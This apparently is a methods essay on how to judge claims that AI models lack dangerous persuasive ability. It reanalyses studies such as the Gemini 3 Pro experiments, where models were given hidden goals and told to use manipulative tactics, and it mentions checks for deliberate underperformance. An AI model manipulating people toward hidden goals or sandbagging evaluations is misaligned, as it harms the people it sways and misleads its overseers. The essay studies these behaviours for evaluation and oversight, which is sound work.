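The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on Gemini 3 Pro show how far a result can shift from one topic to another. About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two investment funds, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. The funds, food supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants believed they were deciding about real bonus money.

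The table compares the cards with the model instructed to manipulate. It gives odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the AI favoured | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
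| Moved much further towards their own first view | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Committed some of their bonus | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

A team that ran only the health experiments could have correctly reported that the AI raised the odds of strengthening a person's view by no more than a third. In finance, the lower end of the interval for the odds ratio on the same outcome is 3.65.

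The cards used as the comparator explain part of this gap. The health cards quoted reviews attributed to focus groups, and 58% of people whose cards agreed with their initial view moved much further towards it. In finance only 17% did, so the AI had more room to do better. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that safety training on health subjects made the model less engaging, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health.

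The comparisons between countries don't show whether the AI's effect varies, because they pooled the people who talked to the AI with those who read cards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Between the UK and the US, the paper's text reports 9 nonsignificant comparisons out of 14, while its table lists 12 comparisons, of which 7 are nonsignificant. If people in one country commit their bonus more readily whatever they read, these tests will show a difference even when the AI has the same effect everywhere. To show that the AI's effect varies, the researchers would have to test whether the gap between the AI and card groups differs between countries.

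A bound in percentage points from one country can fail to hold in another, even when the AI has the same effect on the odds in both. An odds ratio of 1.25 would raise the donation rate from 10% to 12.2% in one country and from 40% to 45.5% in another. The increase would be below a 3-point limit in the first country and above it in the second.

In the public policy experiments, the number of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to their effect. Instructions to manipulate raised the share of the model's replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but 14.7% of participants donated after talking to that model, compared with 14.6% for the model without those instructions. The interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to 2.9 percentage points, so a modest effect remains possible. A small effect also does not show that the model rarely manipulates. Appeals to fear and guilt were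 associated with less change in belief, and attacks on an out-group with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because a participant is resisting.

The audience can matter within one country too. In the 2026 trial, the AI's lead over human persuaders was about 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. All participants had volunteered for online studies, and people who would never volunteer may respond differently.

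### One conversation or many

Most of these experiments measure a single conversation, which in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in those experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. Suppose a study establishes that one conversation moves opinion by at most 3 points, and that 40% of the shift survives each month. If a person has such a conversation every month and each adds the full 3 points, the total levels off at

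3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 points

just after each conversation. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it levels off at about 16. This is probably too high, because people have less room to move after each conversation and may tire of the arguments. But the bound of 3 points from a single conversation excludes neither figure.

### Pooling several studies

A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of the results of several studies, so it can draw on more than one setting. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an advantage of 0.4 points, with an interval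 from about −1 to 1.9. The whole interval would then be well below a limit of 3 points on the average advantage.

The studies' estimates varied much more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences between studies, was 76%. The average can be close to zero because the AI did better in some settings and worse in others, so someone about to use an AI in a new setting needs to know how widely the true effects vary.

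A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting should fall:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²).

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is 2.23 for 12 comparisons. If the arms were of equal size, the sample sizes and I² that Hölbling and colleagues report imply a τ of about 0.10, which reproduces the width of their confidence interval. With an SE of 0.036, the 95% prediction interval is about −0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations, or −4 to 5 points. The average advantage is almost certainly below 2 points, but the AI's advantage in the next setting has about a one in eight chance of exceeding 3 points.

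Studying more settings would give a more precise average but would not shrink τ, which measures how much the true effect varies between settings. Researchers can narrow the prediction interval only by explaining that variation. Hölbling and colleagues tried this with a model that included the type of AI, the subject, and whether people had a conversation or read a message. It accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. But it estimated five effects from 12 data points, and in its results GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were held constant. The researchers warn that the model may be fitting noise.

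A prediction interval also assumes that the next setting resembles the earlier ones. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 2026 trial, newer models in live conversation led the human groups by 4.1 to 8.2 points, mostly above the upper end of the interval.

The choice of studies also matters. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a system of AI agents repeat the meta-analysis in July 2026. The team included two of the three people who did the original. The system pooled 20 estimates from 8 studies, 5 of which were in the original, and got an average of 0.143 standard deviations (0.059 to 0.226), with an I² of 88%. It also accepted comparators other than human persuaders and included a study of message preferences that the lead author of the original judged irrelevant.

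Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by 0.12 standard deviations, within the 0.20 tolerance other researchers had used. That tolerance equals 4 points on the 100-point scale, more than the 3-point limit. The upper end of the interval moved from 1.9 points to 4.5, changing the result from a pass to a fail.

### Widening the claim honestly

Researchers can make a bound apply to more settings without recruiting more people by spreading the same participants over several topics and audiences. The table shows results for the invented study with 934 people per arm and an estimated advantage of 0.5 points, assuming that the true advantage varies between settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, as the meta-analysis suggests.

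| What the claim covers | Upper bound, one setting tested | Upper bound, ten settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| The settings tested | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| The average across all similar settings | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |
| One new setting | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |

With ten settings, the study can support a 3-point limit on the average across settings, but not for a new setting. More participants would not help much, because the variation between settings would remain. The researchers can instead list the settings the claim covers and require the AI to pass in each one, or accept a higher limit for untested settings.

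The testers should also use the strongest elicitation methods they can find for the outcome being tested, and publish what they tried. They can check their result against those from other laboratories. In the first two experiments of the 2026 trial, the AI models moved opinions by 13.9 points compared with an unrelated chat. If a newer model moves them by only 5 points in a similar test, poor prompting or low-effort answers are more likely explanations than a lack of ability.

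No team can test every condition, so researchers can set aside part of the limit for the conditions they did not test. With a limit of 3 points and an allowance of 2, the study has to rule out an advantage of 1 point. If the AI has no advantage, this takes about nine times as many people as ruling out 3 points. As with the limit, researchers should fix the allowance and give their reasons before they see the data. They can start from measured gains like those in the 2025 experiments, but these may not carry over to newer models. The facts-and-evidence prompt, for example, helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o.

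Finally, a bound needs an expiry condition. The two versions of GPT-4o were less than eight months apart and differed by 3.5 points. At that pace, a 1-point margin between an AI's bound and the limit would be gone in a little over two months. That rate comes from one pair of versions and is probably faster than usual, but it shows that a change in post-training should end the claim even if the model keeps its name and size. A developer could also end the claim when the model gains a new ability, such as remembering past conversations, or when a successor uses about four times the computing power in pretraining, which is worth about 1 point by the 2025 estimate.

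A bound can stop being valid even if the model never changes, because someone may publish a better way to prompt it. If the developer offers the model only through its own service, it can then test the model again and restrict it. Published weights cannot be taken back, so a bound set before their release has to allow for prompts and training methods that nobody has invented yet.

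## Checking whether a published evaluation supports its claim

People who rely on a rule-out claim usually have only the published account of the study. To check the claim, they need the number of independent units in each arm, the confidence interval for the comparison, the margin, a description of the elicitation, and evidence that the researchers set the margin before they saw the data. Published evaluations often leave out several of these. A reader can usually reconstruct a missing interval, at least roughly, but not a margin that the researchers never set.

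### Finding the five things

The number per arm is smaller than the total in the abstract. A study with 1,200 participants, three chatbots and a control group has 300 people per arm before exclusions. It has even fewer for an outcome that only some people can show, such as switching from opposing a policy to supporting it.

The interval must be for the same comparison as the claim. If a developer compares each of two models with the same control group and then concludes that the models do not differ, the reader needs an interval for the difference between the models.

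A margin is a number in the units of the outcome, such as 3 points or an odds ratio of 1.2, so a word like "substantial" doesn't count. If the researchers don't give a margin, readers can choose one based on the decision they are making and compare the upper bound on the effect with it. They should choose it before looking at the results, for the same reason researchers should.

To judge the elicitation, it helps to know the exact model version, whether its safeguards were on, the instructions it received, and how many other prompts the testers tried.

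Evidence that the margin was set in advance must be dated. The best kind is a preregistration, a plan that the researchers filed with a public registry before collecting data. An identical threshold in the developer's earlier policy, or in its report on a previous model, also counts.

### Reconstructing a missing interval

An interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, so the reader's task is to find the standard error. Several kinds of published numbers are enough:

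| What the researchers published | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Percentages and group sizes | √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) |
| Standard deviations and group sizes | √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) |
| The difference and its exact p-value | The difference divided by the number of standard errors that the p-value corresponds to |
| A 95% interval | The width of the interval divided by 3.92 |

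Suppose the only published results from the invented study with 100 people per arm were the 2-point difference and p = 0.48. That p-value means the estimate is 0.71 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 2 / 0.71, or about 2.8 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives the one-sided upper bound of 6.7 points again.

For an odds ratio, the reader has to take natural logarithms first. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the odds ratio for signing a petition after talking to the AI was 1.34, with an interval from 1.13 to 1.58. The logarithms of the two ends are 0.122 and 0.457, so the standard error is 0.335 / 3.92, or 0.086. The one-sided upper bound on the logarithm is 0.293 + 1.645 × 0.086 = 0.434, or an odds ratio of 1.54. If 30% of people sign after reading the cards, that bound corresponds to about 40% signing after the AI conversation,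 a rise of 10 points.

Researchers sometimes publish only the group sizes and the words "not significant". The observed difference must then lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the upper bound is at most about 3.6 standard errors above zero (1.96 + 1.645). To estimate the standard error, the reader also needs a rough idea of the spread or the base rate, which similar studies can supply.

Reconstructed intervals are approximate. They are too narrow if the researchers ignored clustering, and too wide if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier opinions but the reader's reconstruction does not. A standard error calculated from a p-value corrected for multiple comparisons will also be too large.

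### The Gemini 3 Pro manipulation study

Readers can try this on a study in the safety report that Google DeepMind published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro and an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot over several turns, and the others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. The company instructed the chatbot to win the person over to a given position and listed manipulative techniques it could use. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the company recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

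The company reported that both models differed significantly from the flashcards on most measures and that the two models did not differ significantly from each other. It added that the results "did not near alert thresholds", scores meant to warn that a model is approaching a critical capability level.

The estimates appear only in a chart. Neither the text nor the caption gives an odds ratio, confidence interval, p-value or threshold value, so the reader has to start from the group sizes, which are also unclear. The caption lists 421 people in the manipulative condition and 189 controls "for each model", but these add up to 610, the total for the whole study.

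The two models may have shared the 421 people, about 210 each, since groups of 189, 210 and 211 are roughly what random assignment to three equal arms would produce. Alternatively, each model may have had its own 610 participants, about two-thirds of whom talked to the chatbot. This fits the caption's wording better but not the description of 610 as the total. The main text of the later paper by Akbulut and colleagues, which expands on this study, does not settle this because its nine experiments tested only Gemini 3 Pro. Sharing seems more likely and is also the more cautious assumption.

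The table shows what the comparison between the two models could establish under each explanation. It assumes that 30% of people show the outcome after talking to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the text does not give the actual rate.

| | 421 people per model | About 210 people per model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference the study would find 80% of the time | 9 points | 12.5 points |
| Largest observed difference that would be nonsignificant | 6.2 points | 8.8 points |
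| Upper bound on Gemini 3 Pro's advantage, if the models came out level | 5.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Upper bound on Gemini 3 Pro's advantage, if it only just missed significance | 11.4 points | 16.1 points |

The assumed rate matters less than the number of people. At an assumed rate of 15%, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 or 10 points, depending on the number of people. At 50%, the difference would have to be about 10 or 14 points.

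The company used odds ratios, and the differences of 9 and 12.5 points correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.7. In the later public policy experiments, the AI's advantage over flashcards was below 1.5 on three of the four outcomes. The November study could therefore have missed a difference between the two models as large as that advantage. If Gemini 3 Pro raised the rate from 30% to 35%, the study would have found a significant difference only about one time in three with 421 people per model and one time in five with 210.

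The comparison of beliefs may be even weaker. In the later paper, the measure of switching sides included only people who initially disagreed with the AI's side, and the measure of strengthening a view included everyone else. If the company did the same in November and the participants split evenly, each measure used half of them, or 105 people per model. The study would then usually detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

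In the claim's favor, the company found no significant difference between the models on any of the several outcomes it measured, which is better evidence than one nonsignificant result. But the outcomes came from the same people, so they don't count as separate studies.

The company would have needed about 1,040 people per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the two models were truly equal. With 421 people per model, the chance was slightly under 50%, and with 210 it was about 30%.

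The comparison with the flashcards gives firmer evidence. It is also the relevant one for the capability level, which the company defines relative to a world without generative AI. With 189 people reading cards and 30% of them showing the outcome, a difference has to reach about 8 or 9 percentage points to be significant. Most measures showed significant differences, so both chatbots probably moved noticeably more people than the cards did, although significant estimates tend to be too high. The study therefore shows that the models can influence people when instructed to manipulate them.

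Whether the effect is small enough depends on the alert threshold. The one-sided upper bound on the advantage over the cards would be about 7 points above the estimate. If the threshold were 20 points, an estimate of 10 would support the rule-out claim because its bound would be about 17. An estimate of 15 would not, because its bound would be about 22, although someone comparing only the estimate with the threshold might call 15 "not near" 20. Google DeepMind does not explain whether it compared the threshold with the estimate or with the upper bound, or when it set the threshold.

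The same report bases another null result on this study. In automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was told to persuade. The company wrote that it "did not see evidence" that this made the model more effective. But the study would often miss a 9-point gain, so it was unlikely to produce such evidence.

The report is more informative about elicitation. It describes the manipulative instructions in general terms, and the results in the chart are for the final version of the model. The company ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every risk area and found none, but its staff read transcripts for signs of it only in the AI research and misalignment tests. The report does not specify whether the chatbot's safeguards were active during the manipulation study. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts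 on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and few of the answers were overtly harmful. This test measures whether the model will write harmful content, not how persuasive the model could be.

The March 2026 paper by Akbulut and colleagues filled some of the gaps. It gives odds ratios with 95% intervals for every outcome, lists the number of participants in each country (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India), and makes the testing materials public. Its main analysis uses ordinary significance tests, so readers who want to rule out an effect have to choose a limit and compare the intervals with it. The paper does not repeat the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

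### How often AI developers publish these details

The best-known checklist for reports on dangerous capabilities comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Among other things, it asks developers to state

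- what results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability
- how uncertain the scores are and how many times they ran the test
- what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they preregistered it.

When a developer has good reasons to withhold some details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them. A company that doesn't want to publish its most manipulative prompts could do the same.

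*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard, which its three authors helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed, because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and 8 of those were met in full by one or more. No report even partly met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and the conditions that would falsify the conclusion.

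Individual tests met fewer criteria than those totals suggest. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and none in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23. All three companies used versions of the same virology skills test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but the company left out the human expert scores that the other two gave. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine the results into a risk rating. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally.

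Two of the examples from Reed and colleagues are relevant to claims of "no improvement over the previous model". OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, using single-answer questions. When the test's creators later ran a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, though, the experts had answered a harder version.

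A wider survey, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they described the context of the evaluations, such as who ran them and under what conditions. Developers, government institutes and independent testers wrote the reports. Each of nine items scored 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered thoroughly. The average score was 0.86.

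| What the report included | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 |
| The evaluators' access to the model, computing power or time | 7 |
| How the organisation chose the evaluators, or their conflicts of interest | 3 |
| Conditions under which the result would become out of date | 0 |

The last row matters for rule-out claims because a bound needs an expiry condition. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a report stating that it had no outside review could score full marks on that item.

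The largest count of missing settings comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When a developer and an outside group had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outside groups' contained 16.6% on average. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and converted log files, so a developer may have published a missing setting elsewhere.

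Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for sample size, so chance probably explains some of these differences. A reader who sees only one score cannot tell whether another laboratory would reproduce it.

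None of these counts is specific to persuasion or deception. Human persuasion experiments have participants, arms and a control group, which benchmark tests lack, and researchers with a background in social science may report those details more carefully than developers report benchmark scores. The counts show that omissions are common in reports on AI models, but they don't measure what share of persuasion studies lack an interval or a margin.

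### Fields that tested their own null claims

In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of 158 articles published in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023. Nearly three-quarters (203) were flat statements such as "D has no effect on Y", with no mention of statistical significance, effect size or a lack of evidence.

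Fitzgerald then reran the analyses wherever the data were public and the results could be put on a common scale, which left 876 estimates behind 135 claims in 81 articles. He tested each against two generous margins, 0.2 standard deviations (4 points in the invented study) and a correlation of 0.1. Depending on the margin and the method, between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed, meaning that the data could not exclude an effect at least as large as the margin.

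Low power explains part of the result, since about a third of the estimates had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A failure does not show that the claim was wrong, and since a typical claim rested on four estimates, one imprecise estimate does not necessarily undermine it. But the failure rate was far above the 11% to 13% that was the median acceptable rate among 62 researchers Fitzgerald surveyed. Their median prediction of the actual rate was 35% to 38%, so they already distrusted many of the null results in their own field.

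Fitzgerald recommends setting margins by surveying independent experts or people affected by the decision, which makes it harder for researchers to choose a convenient number. He also wants researchers to be able to report a result as inconclusive, instead of having to classify every estimate as "effect" or "no effect".

The closest parallel within AI is compressed models. Developers often store a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run, then announce that the smaller version is as good as the original. This is an equivalence claim, usually based on a difference of a fraction of a point on a benchmark. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, using a protocol fixed before the analysis. Of 17 candidates, 16 met the criteria. None of the 16 came with a numerical margin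 set in advance or the item-by-item results needed to repeat the comparison on the tasks in question. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a number measured afterwards.

Five of the 16 reported too little to check numerically. Of the other 11, only one used fewer test items than an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would need, so sample size was a smaller problem than the missing margin. However, that count assumes that the two models are truly equal, and it relies on Singh's estimate of how often their answers differ.

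Singh's count of claims with too few items changed with the choice of margin. An early version of the analysis used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's margin, and the count was five, then four after a correction. Singh later withdrew this reading because a measured result is not a standard set beforehand. Returning to the 2-point margin fixed in the protocol brought the count back to one.

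The audit also shows why equal averages are weak evidence that two models behave alike. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In an extreme case with 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong. Similarly, two models in a persuasion study could have the same average effect but sway people on different topics. Researchers usually can't compare two models' effects on the same person, because each participant talks to only one model, but they can publish the results by topic and by starting opinion.

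Most of the published comparisons were inconclusive. In the older group of models, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a significant difference and 69.2% showed neither. In the newer group, 77.7% showed neither. Compression had become gentler, but the tests were still too small to prove it.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments and standards bodies generally ask developers to evaluate models but are less specific about what to publish. Staufer and colleagues scored 21 governance documents on whether they required or recommended reporting the nine items in their survey. Only 8 covered conflicts of interest and the integrity of the process, and only 2 covered the evaluators' access and resources.

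The European Union scored highest among the regulators. Its AI Act and the third draft of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI together covered all nine items. The Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covered eight, missing only access and resources. An item counted as covered if a document mentioned it, however briefly. The EU has since replaced the draft with a final Code, so its score may no longer apply.

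None of the nine items is a sample size, a confidence interval or a margin, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still report a nonsignificant difference as evidence of safety. The STREAM checklist comes closer because it includes reporting uncertainty and the results that would rule out a capability. But it is voluntary, and its first version excludes studies with human participants. McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend it to further risks fairly easily.

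Singh's proposed reporting rules would be a good addition for persuasion studies. Under these rules, developers would declare a margin, run the equivalence test against it, report the required and actual sample sizes, show how much individual results changed as well as the average, and release the item-by-item data. A persuasion team could follow all five rules by publishing each participant's anonymised ratings, with the arm and topic, which would let readers calculate any interval they need.

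### A checklist for readers

1. Which model, comparator, outcome and group of people does the claim cover, and did the study test that combination?
2. How many independent participants, persuaders, topics or games were in each arm of the comparison behind the claim?
3. What is the upper end of the interval for that comparison? If the researchers did not publish it, reconstruct it, using the less favourable assumption wherever the numbers are unclear.
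4. Did the researchers state a numerical margin, and is the upper end below it? If they stated none, is it below the limit that matters for your decision?
5. Does a dated document show that they chose the margin before seeing the data?
6. Which prompts, tools and extra training did they try, and were the model's safeguards active?
7. Could the test have detected a dangerous model, or might inattentive participants, an easy format or a weak judge have hidden the difference?
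8. What change to the model or its use would end the claim?
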